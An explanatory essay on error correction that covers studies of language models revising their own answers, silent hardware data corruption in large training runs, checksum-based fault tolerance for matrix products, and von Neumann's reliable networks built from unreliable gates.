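A model asked to revise its answers can correct some wrong ones without detecting any errors. If it has probability p of answering a question correctly, and it ignores its first answer and tries again, it corrects a wrong answer with probability p and replaces a right answer with a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Average accuracy stays the same, so revision is useful only if it does better than answering again from scratch.

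Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the two-rate model on eight language models and eight datasets. They estimated c and d from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured values, and the final accuracy didn't depend on the starting accuracy.

The formula treats c and d as constant, but they are averages over questions that may differ a lot. Suppose each round repairs 40% of one half of the wrong answers and none of the other half. Then c is 20% in the first round and 15% in the second. Even if revision never spoils a correct answer, a model that starts at 80% accuracy will level off at 90%, although the formula predicts 100%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real revision can be much more complex than their theory.

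### Early results

In 2023, Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and then use the review to answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. These figures come from 200 questions, so the first round resulted in a net loss of eight correct answers. GPT-3.5 lost only about one percentage point on GSM8K, but on a multiple-choice test of common sense it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and the request for a review may have led the model to choose them. Other wordings of the request changed the size of the loss, but none improved accuracy.

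Earlier studies had reported gains from revision, but Huang and colleagues traced some of them to the use of the answer key. In those studies, the experimenters stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one and d was zero. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense test rose from 75.8% to 89.7% this way. But even random guessing improves on a multiple-choice test if someone says after each guess whether it was right.

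Other gains occurred because the first prompt was incomplete. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised the score on a writing task from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision and 75.1 with it.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies published up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone leads to successful revision, except in tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately. Revision also worked when the model had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training. They consider producing good feedback the main difficulty.

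Kamoi and colleagues also describe what a fair test requires. The first answer should be the best the model can give using the same information it will have when revising. If the model can use a search engine only when revising, for example, a gain may show only that searching helps. To show that revision is better than other methods, a study must also compare it with strong alternatives such as voting.

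### Tasks that let a model check itself

Newer models do better, especially on tasks with a clear test of correctness. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers on several benchmarks. One was SAT, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. A correct assignment can be very hard to find but is easy to check. The other benchmarks included BBEH, a set of reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

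Stav and colleagues report repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. Dividing by the number of wrong and right first answers gives c and d:

| Model and task | Accuracy at first | c | d | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |
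| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

On Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, a model can check its answer against each part of the formula, so it corrects many wrong answers and changes few right ones to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's revised answer was right 12% of the time after a wrong first answer and 23% of the time after a right one. Revising was therefore close to answering the question again from scratch, and the small gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

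Revision gave a significant gain on every benchmark when results were pooled over the five models. Within BBEH, the gains tended to be larger on subtasks whose answers two other language models judged easier to verify. The negative findings of 2023 therefore don't hold for all tasks and models. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with voting, so their results can't establish whether revision is the best use of the extra calls. For SAT, an ordinary program can check each answer exactly.

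### Training a model to revise

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes training Google's Gemini models to revise their answers. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 problems from MATH on its first attempt. When it revised its answers, it corrected 23 and made errors in 79 that had been right, which lowered its accuracy to 41.4%.

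A model can be trained to revise its answers by imitating examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one. When Kumar and colleagues tried this, revision raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points in the best version. One problem was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, while the trained model made different ones. As training went on, the model got better at repairing a fixed set of answers but worse at repairing its own. It also learned to make few changes. After the researchers added examples in which the first answer was already right, one version's revisions never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

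Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on its own mistakes. But the model can earn just as much reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it, so it still learns not to revise.

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe, a training method with two stages. The first stage rewards correct second answers and penalises the model if its first answers drift from the original model's. The second stage rewards correct answers on both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and an equal penalty for turning a right answer into a wrong one.

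With SCoRe, accuracy on the same 500 problems was 60.0% before revision and 64.4% after. The revisions repaired 29 answers and spoiled 7, so the share of wrong answers repaired (c) rose from about 10% to 14.5%, and the share of right answers spoiled (d) fell from 30% to about 2%. Most of the improvement in revision came from spoiling fewer right answers. The gain from revision was 2.2 points instead of 4.4 without the first stage, and 2.6 points without the bonus.

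Kumar and colleagues also compared voting with and without revision, using the same total number of solutions. Voting over 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5. This is good evidence that trained revision can improve accuracy more than extra samples, although they trained the model for only one round of revision and further rounds may help less.

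*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) also reports that artificial examples failed to teach self-correction, even on small multiplication and Sudoku problems. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) instead proposes having the model correct mistakes while it is still writing its solution. The training first improves individual steps, then teaches the model to mark a step as wrong and write a replacement.

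### The same error in the user's words

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it can't detect it or because it doesn't check for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own reply starts with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there.

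Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot (the relative drop in accuracy) is 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

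Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem largely to training data. In most datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the median counts were 30 and 170. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

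However, the models hadn't made these mistakes themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower limit on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch. But the models still missed about nine in ten errors when they appeared in the user's message, so the blind spot explains only a small part of why models fail to correct errors they make themselves. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how many right answers adding "Wait" would turn into wrong ones.

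The placement of an instruction can also affect whether a model corrects itself. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), a model repeated its error when an instruction to reconsider appeared in the middle of its own reasoning, but corrected it when the same instruction came as a new message from the user. Both versions had the same limit on response length, so a larger allowance for reasoning can't explain the difference.

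### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, often including phrases such as "wait, let me check". *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines backtracking as returning to an earlier point in the reasoning to try a different continuation. According to Tsui, reasoning models have little or no blind spot for inserted errors, but this doesn't establish how often they correct errors they make themselves.

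In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight open reasoning models on mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every place where a chain reached a possible final answer, and treated everything after the first such answer as reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

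When Kang and colleagues stopped the model Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, it averaged 80.9% accuracy, compared with 84.7% when it continued. The additional reasoning added only 3.8 percentage points, but this removed about a fifth of the errors. The researchers' method doesn't count repairs that a model makes before it reaches any answer, such as correcting a multiplication halfway through.

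To find out why training on long chains helps, Kang and colleagues cut chains off at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth. They trained two small models on each version, using 28 million tokens each time. Models trained on the longest chains were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 points of this gain came from better first answers. Including more examples of successful repairs made no consistent difference. In two other models, reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers, by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and reflection added at most 0.3 points.

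Backtracking also uses computation that could go into separate attempts. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two using equal computation. They trained one set of small models on the records of a search program, including its dead ends, and another set on correct solutions only. The first set searched within a single long output, while the second made many separate attempts and was counted as successful if any was right.

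Qin and colleagues found that separate attempts did better than backtracking on CountDown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target, but worse on hard Sudoku puzzles. On CountDown, the backtracking models had copied the search program's inefficient strategy, and reinforcement learning later helped them find better ones. The comparison somewhat favours separate attempts because it assumes a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt. Such a checker exists for the games they chose. Their models were also far smaller than those in general use.

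Counting backtracks in ordinary chains can be a misleading way to judge whether backtracking helps. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) finds fewer backtracks in correct chains than in incorrect ones, but hard questions can cause both more backtracking and more errors.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence of repairs, in models that reason through internal steps without writing them out. The study tracked which multiple-choice answer the model ranked highest at each step. In 52% of backtracks, the model switched to the right answer. In 72%, it abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question, so it abandoned a right answer in at most 28%. Backtracking therefore corrected answers at least 1.8 times as often as it spoiled them.

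A model can also reach the right answer without correcting an earlier error in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that often answer correctly after researchers insert an error into their chain of thought. Such a model might be ignoring the chain and solving the question again, so one test hides the question and leaves only the faulty chain.

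Reasoning models repair some of their own errors, but in the models that Kang and colleagues studied, most of the benefit of training came from better first answers. That evidence comes from mathematics and open models from 2025, so the balance may differ in newer models.

### Keeping only the changes that recur

Over-correction means changing things that were already right. When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to revise its clues in the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. They suggest treating such a high rate of change as a sign that the prompt or the task needs adjusting.

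*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) uses a vote to limit unnecessary changes. A model corrects the same text eight times. An ordinary program then lists the edits in each version and applies only those that appear in at least a set number of versions. The user chooses this number by testing different values on texts with known corrections.

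On a set of web texts with few errors, Llama-3.1-8B did best when an edit was kept only if all eight versions contained it. Compared with a single correction, this vote raised the share of its edits that were correct from 19.8% to 37.9%, but lowered the share of needed edits that it made from 61.5% to 33.1%. For every 100 needed edits, the vote made about 54 other changes, compared with 249 for a single correction.

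This trade-off is worthwhile when most of the text is already right, but not always otherwise. When the task also included improving the style, the vote slightly lowered two of three models' scores on the main measure of correct edits.

The two-rate model shows how requiring agreement between revisions can protect accuracy while reducing the number of repairs. With a = 0.8, c = 0.2 and d = 0.1, if the user accepts a change only when two independent revisions both make it, the repair rate falls to 0.04 and the spoiling rate to at most 0.01. Accuracy then stays at 80% or slightly above, instead of falling to 76%, but revision repairs only one wrong answer in 25. If the model tends to repair the same wrong answers each time, more of the repairs are kept. If it makes the same unnecessary change every time, the user will accept that change too. Goto and colleagues tested only grammar correction,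 where it is easy to tell whether two edits are the same.

### What a decoder has that revision lacks

A nearest-codeword decoder has c = 1 and d = 0 within its decoding radius. Ordinary answers have no minimum distance to guarantee this, and a wrong answer to a legal question can be as fluent and consistent as the right one. A SAT formula provides some redundancy because a correct answer must satisfy every clause, but a violated clause doesn't determine the right answer.

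When a model checks its own answer, whatever caused an error can also hide it. For example, a gap in the training data can lead to a mistake and also make the mistake look right on rereading. Hamming's check digits avoid this problem because they depend on a simple rule that has nothing to do with why a relay failed. A model is more likely to notice a chance slip on a question it usually gets right, but a vote over fresh samples would probably correct that slip too. Revision without outside help adds the most when checking an answer is easier than finding it.

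Knowing where the error is also helps less than it does in an error-correcting code. The remaining symbols of a codeword can determine an erased value, but a model that has located a wrong step still has to work out the right one. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four open models failed mainly because they didn't detect errors while reasoning. Even when the researchers located the error for them, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

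## Detecting and correcting hardware errors while a network runs

Arithmetic has exact rules for checking whether a result is right, which a language model lacks when it rereads its own answer. A simple program or circuit can therefore often detect a chip's mistakes, and sometimes repair them, without using any information about the network's task.

Hardware errors differ in how long their cause lasts. A soft error is a one-off event, such as a particle strike or voltage fluctuation that flips a bit but leaves the chip undamaged. A permanent fault is a lasting defect, often from manufacturing, and an intermittent fault comes and goes with temperature or workload. Any of these can crash a program, which makes the problem visible. If the program instead continues with a wrong value and no warning, the result is called silent data corruption.

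Error-correcting codes derived from Hamming's protect the memory of most large systems, but they don't detect errors in arithmetic. If a multiplier produces 58 instead of 50, the memory stores 58 with valid check digits.

### Corruption in large training runs

Training a large model occupies thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months, so even very rare faults occur. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' main memory and six to silent data corruption, or about one case of silent corruption per 400 years of a single GPU's time. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Google, of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures include only the corruption that someone noticed. *LLM-PRISM* also notes that heavy workloads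 can activate defects that factory tests miss.

The errors also tend to come from a few bad machines. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical problems, including silent data corruption, caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and finding a cause took several hours to several days. Repeating a calculation on the same machine is therefore a weak check, because a lasting defect can corrupt both results.

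Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 servers, or nodes, that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both. Their software fixed the order of every operation so healthy nodes gave identical results, and any difference had to come from the hardware. In one experiment, they compared the two nodes' results after each part of the network and overwrote the wrong values, which kept errors from building up. In another, they let the errors accumulate while fine-tuning the model Mistral-7B to answer multiple-choice questions. The table shows four of the faulty nodes.

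| Node | Wrong values per million in attention results | Largest error in the gradient | Accuracy after fine-tuning on CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0% | 90.8% |
| 11 | 28,900 | 5.1% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 4,780 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 15.5 | 3.7% | 90.5% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.4% | 0% |

Each training step uses a list of numbers called the gradient to work out how to change the weights. Even on the worst node, errors changed the gradient by only about a twentieth of its size. Most fine-tuned models were about as accurate as the one from the healthy node, and their answers differed from that model's no more than if Ma and colleagues had shuffled the training data differently. But the number of errors was a poor guide to the damage. On node 6, which made very few errors in the first experiment, the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) jumped near the end of the run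 and the model never recovered. Models on other nodes had similar jumps earlier and recovered before the run ended.

The error counts may be too low, because comparing results after every part of the network slowed the chips down, and the chips made fewer errors under less load. Node 14 made only occasional errors in that experiment, but its gradients were wrong at every step when Ma and colleagues synchronised the nodes once per step.

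### Flipping bits on purpose

Few researchers have access to faulty machines, so most inject faults into healthy ones. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) does this while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, and reports that a fault in one place can seriously disrupt training.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in a GPU's registers, the small stores that hold the values an instruction works on, while language models were in use. They tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, and counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or any output token changed. One flipped bit made 21.7% of runs abnormal on average, and eight made 85.6% abnormal. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, eight would do so in 1 − 0.783⁸,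 or about 86%, of runs. The faults were therefore almost independent in their effects, which is unsurprising because Chai and colleagues chose each location separately at random.

The harm a bit flip does depends on which bit it hits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the number by about one part in ten million, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent, bit 30, multiplies or divides it by 2¹²⁸. In one run, this turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips in bits 0 to 12 silently changed the output in less than 1% of runs, but flips in bit 30 did so in up to 24.2%. Flips in bit 31, the sign, were far less harmful than those in bit 30.

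Even flips in the low bits, 0 to 12, caused a crash in about 17% of runs, because registers also hold memory addresses and a slightly wrong address can crash the program. Instructions that shift bits or calculate addresses were the most vulnerable, but they are rare in language models. The additions and matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation were among the least vulnerable. Floating-point instructions still accounted for 59% of the silent errors.

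Chai and colleagues also measured how often an error in one component's result changed the model's output. For the output layer, which scores every possible next token, this happened more than 18% of the time in the smallest Qwen3 model. The rate was about 3% to 6% for the attention and feed-forward components, and generally less than 2% for normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size. The most sensitive layers varied between models. In the larger Llama 3.2 model, the rate was nearly 30% for the first layer, while in the Qwen3 models later layers were the most sensitive.

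In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) injected errors into the matrix products of two language models and found that the most sensitive products were those whose results go on to a normalisation step. This is compatible with the earlier finding about normalisation, though it appears to contradict it, because an error before normalisation is much worse than one after it. Suppose a layer divides 1,000 values of size 1 by their root mean square, which is also 1. If a fault turns one value into a million, the root mean square rises to about 31,600, and the division shrinks all the other values almost to zero. An error after the division affects only one value at first.

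### Checksums for a matrix product

Since most of a network's arithmetic consists of matrix products, a cheap way to check them covers most of the work. Huang and Abraham published one in 1984, called algorithm-based fault tolerance. It uses the fact that the sums of a product's rows and columns can also be worked out directly from the two original matrices. For example,

[[1, 2], [3, 4]] × [[5, 6], [7, 8]] = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

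The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by the second matrix gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which must be the product's column sums. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying the first matrix by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which must be the product's row sums.

Suppose the chip returns 58 instead of 50. The second row then adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the second column to 80 instead of 72. The error must be where this row and column meet, and both sums are too large by 8, so subtracting 8 from the entry there restores the correct value. If a row check fails but every column check holds, the checksum itself is probably wrong.

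Like any code, this one has a limited decoding radius. If 19 and 50 are both 8 too large, every row and column sum is 8 too large. The same would happen if 22 and 43 were both 8 too large, so the checks detect the errors but can't locate them. If 19 and 50 are 8 too large and 22 and 43 are 8 too small, the errors cancel and every check passes.

Multiplying two n × n matrices the standard way takes n³ multiplications, and the checksums take about 2n² more, plus some additions. For n = 4,096, the checksums add 0.05% to the multiplications, whereas computing the product twice adds 100%. Because a trained network's weights don't change, the system can compute the checksums of the weight matrix in advance, as Redinbo points out. Checksums computed from the correct weights can also reveal later damage to the stored weights.

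### Rounding blurs the check

The two ways of computing a sum agree exactly in the example because it uses whole numbers. Neural networks mostly use rounded numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, 256 + 1 gives 256 because the format keeps only eight significant binary digits. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a different total. A check has to allow for some mismatch, so it misses any error smaller than this tolerance.

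Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty nodes, using 32-bit arithmetic. The checks raised frequent alarms on one node and few or none on the others. They suggest that the other nodes raised so few alarms because many errors were too small to exceed the tolerance, because the extra work of checking lowered the load on the chips and so prevented some errors, and because other errors occurred outside the matrix products. When they ran the same checks in bfloat16, even healthy nodes set off alarms.

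This result is discouraging for real hardware, but it doesn't establish how many errors checksums miss. Ma and colleagues compared the alarms with error counts from separate runs in bfloat16, so some nodes may have made few errors while the checks were running.

One recommended way to detect hardware errors is to repeat part of the work on other hardware. Large training runs usually keep many copies of the model, called replicas, which process different data and then combine their gradients. One extra replica could repeat the work of a different replica at each step and compare the results. With 128 replicas, this would require less than 1% more hardware and check each replica once every 128 steps. It would soon catch a machine that makes constant errors, but it would miss almost every one-off error.

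### Repairing only the errors that matter

Ordinary checksums trigger a repair after every error they detect, although many errors don't affect the output. Xie and colleagues designed ReaLM to avoid unnecessary repairs on chips that save energy by running at low voltage, where errors are common. Their models multiply 8-bit integers and store the results as 32-bit integers, so the checksums have no rounding error.

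You can't tell from a single total how serious the errors are. If the entries of a product add up to 1,000 more than they should, there may be one error of 1,000 or a thousand errors of 1. Xie and colleagues found that the less sensitive parts of a network tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones. The parts before normalisation tolerated only small errors. ReaLM's circuit therefore collects statistics on the size and frequency of errors, and starts a repair, such as repeating the calculation or raising the voltage, only when the combination would noticeably harm the model.

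Xie and colleagues measured the harm using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Errors raised it by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. The circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use, and saved up to 35.83% of the energy that earlier protection methods needed. These results come from simulated faults in two fairly small models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The safe limits depend on the network, so a different model would need its own measurements.

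### Nonlinear steps and changing weights

Checksums work for matrix products because these are linear. Between the products, a network applies a nonlinear activation function to each value, after which the checksum may no longer match. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a layer produces 3 and −1, their sum is 2, but ReLU changes the values to 3 and 0, which sum to 3. Comparing this with the original checksum of 2 would indicate an error that didn't happen.

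*CodeNet* (Dutta, Bai and colleagues, 2019) solves this by encoding each layer separately. The system checks and corrects a layer's matrix product, applies the activation function, and encodes the result again for the next layer. Redinbo adds a separate check for the activation function, based on a Taylor series (a polynomial approximation of the function), and repeats any step that fails a check.

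Training poses another problem, because each step changes the weights. Encoding the whole matrix again would take about as much computation as the multiplication that the code protects. CodeNet avoids this by updating the encoded weights directly. Suppose an extra row of the weight matrix holds the sum of all the other rows. A training step adds a multiple of the layer's input x to each row, say 2x to the first and 3x to the second. If these are the only other rows, adding 5x to the extra row keeps it correct. The system therefore sums only the multipliers instead of the entire matrix.

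Dutta and colleagues tested CodeNet by training a network on a cluster of rented computers to recognise handwritten digits. They gave each computer a 0.03% chance of error during each of the most computationally intensive operations. The alternative to CodeNet was to keep two copies of everything and compare them.

| Method | Computers | Time for 2,000 training steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
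| CodeNet | 38 | 2,322 seconds | 89% |
| Two copies | 40 | 14,140 seconds | 89% |

Without protection, accuracy was very poor. Training with two copies took six times as long as with CodeNet because a mismatch doesn't show which copy is right, so training has to go back to the last checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and repeat everything since. CodeNet can correct a limited number of errors without going back. Three copies could also do this by majority vote, but would need about 60 computers.

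CodeNet's advantage depends on how often errors occur. When they are rare, as in the Llama 3 run, occasionally returning to a checkpoint adds little overhead. CodeNet makes more sense for hardware that is deliberately cheap and unreliable. It also tolerates errors in encoding and decoding, except in two very simple verification steps that Dutta and colleagues assume are perfect.

### A code made of the weights themselves

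CodeNet needs extra computers to hold the redundant data. Lu and colleagues instead adjust a trained network's existing weights, without adding any, to satisfy a set of linear equations. For example, they make the last row of a weight matrix equal to minus the sum of the other rows. The layer's outputs then sum to zero before the activation function, and any other total indicates an error in the weights or the arithmetic.

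To locate the faulty weights, the decoder finds the changes with the smallest total absolute size that make all the equations hold again. Suppose three weights a, b and c must satisfy a + c = 0 and b + c = 0, and their correct values are 2, 2 and −2. If a fault changes c to 1, both sums become 3. The decoder could lower a and b by 3 each, a total change of 6, or lower c by 3, a total change of 3. It takes the smaller change and recovers −2. This example is the three-copy code with one sign reversed. Larger codes use far fewer equations per weight, and they work because hardware faults usually damage only a few weights.

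Lu and colleagues used 1,012 equations to protect the 5,120 output-layer weights of a network for CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy stayed close to the original 93.18% with up to 210 faulty weights. They also protected the 200,704 first-layer weights of a network for handwritten digits, and accuracy again stayed close to the original with up to 210 faulty weights.

The equations that provide the redundancy take away about a fifth of the output layer's freedom. Forcing the layer's rows to add up to zero does not by itself reduce accuracy, though Lu and colleagues were surprised that it did so little harm. Imposing this rule alone means subtracting the average row from every row, which changes all ten class scores by the same amount and so leaves the highest score the highest.

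The evidence is stronger for damaged weights than for faulty arithmetic. The simulated arithmetic errors were tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 2 for the weight errors. The method also finds an arithmetic error by subtracting the product of the stored weights and the input from the layer's output, which amounts to repeating the calculation. Checking the sums takes little computation, but decoding is much more demanding than for ordinary binary codes, and Lu and colleagues don't report how long it takes.

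### Errors that become part of the model

Like output codes, all of these methods restore only what the network would have computed on perfect hardware, including its mistakes.

During training, an undetected hardware error can end up in the model's weights. The model from node 6 got every CosmosQA question wrong because its weights were ruined. A healthy machine would multiply those weights correctly, and checksums prepared from them would pass. Going back to a checkpoint would help only if it predated the damage.

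## Building reliable networks from unreliable neurons

Most of these checks and codes still rely on some hardware that never fails, as CodeNet does for its two verification steps. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked whether a network can compute reliably when any of its parts can fail.

The basic component in his model is a gate, which takes a few bits and returns one. Each gate returns the wrong bit with probability e, independently of the others. Without correction, these errors gradually erase whatever the network stores. If a bit passes through s gates that should leave it unchanged, the probability that it is still right is

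1/2 + (1 − 2e)^s / 2

With e = 0.01, this is 57% after 100 gates, only a little better than a coin toss.

### A majority gate that makes mistakes

Suppose three copies of a bit enter a gate that returns the majority, and each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. As in the three-copy code, at least two copies are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. Call this q. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, which has probability q(1 − e), or if the majority is right and the gate fails, which has probability (1 − q)e. Together that makes

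p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

The network can repeat the vote by feeding the outputs of three separate majority gates into a fourth. With e = 1% and a starting error rate of 10%, the rate falls to 3.7%, then 1.4%, 1.06% and 1.03%, where it stays. It can't fall below 1%, because the last gate fails that often whatever its inputs are. The remaining 0.03 percentage points come from cases where two of the three inputs are wrong.

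To find where the error rate settles in general, set p′ equal to p. One solution is always p = 1/2, and dividing it out leaves

(1 − 2e)p² − (1 − 2e)p + e = 0

p = ½ × (1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)))

For e = 0.01, the smaller solution is 0.0103. If e is 1/6 or more, there is no solution below one half, and every round of voting moves the error rate closer to 50%. With the 10% failure rate of the faulty vote counter described at the start, the error rate settles at 14.6%. That is higher than the error rate of a single fresh copy, but it stays at that level however long the network stores the bit.

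### From storing bits to computing with them

The limit of 1/6 applies to preserving a bit. When a gate computes something, its inputs can differ even when all of them are correct, so a single wrong input can change its output. If each of its three inputs is wrong with probability p, the output can be wrong with probability up to e + 3p. Von Neumann therefore put a vote before each computing step. The vote has to lower the error rate enough that three times the new rate, plus e, is no higher than the rate before the vote. This is possible only if e is below 0.73%. With e = 0.41%, the error rate of the results stays at about 2%.

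This construction roughly triples the number of gates with each additional step of the computation. For 160 steps, the factor is 3¹⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which von Neumann compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

Von Neumann's second construction, multiplexing, uses a bundle of N wires for each bit. The bundle represents 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a failure. After each computing step, a restoring step moves the share of wires carrying a 1 back towards 0% or 100%. In the version with majority gates, each gate outputs the majority value of three wires, and its output splits into three new wires. Those three wires are either all right or all wrong, so the network has to shuffle the bundle before the next set of gates to give each gate wires from different sources. Von Neumann suggested a particular way to shuffle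 them but didn't prove that it works.

No single gate determines the value of a bundle, so the network can fail far less often than a single gate does, if something outside the network reads the final bundle reliably. Multiplexing works if gates fail less than 1.07% of the time. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, a computing step fails about 3% of the time with 1,000 wires per bundle, and about three times in ten billion with 10,000. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He concluded that multiplexing was impractical with the technology of his time.

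### Threshold theorems

With multiplexing, a modest increase in the size of the bundles makes the network much more reliable. The modern definition of fault tolerance requires something similar. It concerns Boolean formulas, which are networks of gates in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. According to Zlokapa and colleagues, digital fault tolerance means that faulty gates can simulate a formula of N error-free gates with a probability of error of at most δ, using

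O(N × log^b(N/δ))

gates, where b is a positive constant. This has to work whenever the gates' error rate is below some threshold, which must not depend on N or on the number of steps.

The logarithm comes from building protection in layers. The whole computation fails with probability at most δ if each of its N protected gates fails with probability at most δ/N. Suppose a protected gate, built from ordinary ones, corrects any single fault and therefore fails with probability 100e². The designer can repeat the same plan using protected gates as the parts. Starting from e = 0.1%, the error rate falls to one in 10,000, then one in a million, then one in ten billion. Each layer multiplies the number of gates by a constant but roughly squares the error rate, so the number of gates needed to replace each original gate grows only as a power of the logarithm of N/δ. The threshold in this example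 is 1%, because above it 100e² is greater than e and each layer increases the error rate.

Actual thresholds depend on the gates. A NAND gate returns 0 only if both its inputs are 1, and NAND gates alone can compute any Boolean function. Evans and Pippenger found that formulas of noisy NAND gates have a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no set of two-input gates gives formulas a higher threshold. The table also gives exact thresholds for formulas whose gates have more inputs, and an upper limit for general circuits, where one gate's output can go to several others.

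| Inputs per gate | Threshold for formulas | Upper limit for any circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |

For three-input gates, the threshold is exactly 1/6, so the much lower limits von Neumann found came from his particular constructions. Unger conjectured that 8.9% is also the threshold for circuits of two-input gates, which would close the gap in the first row.

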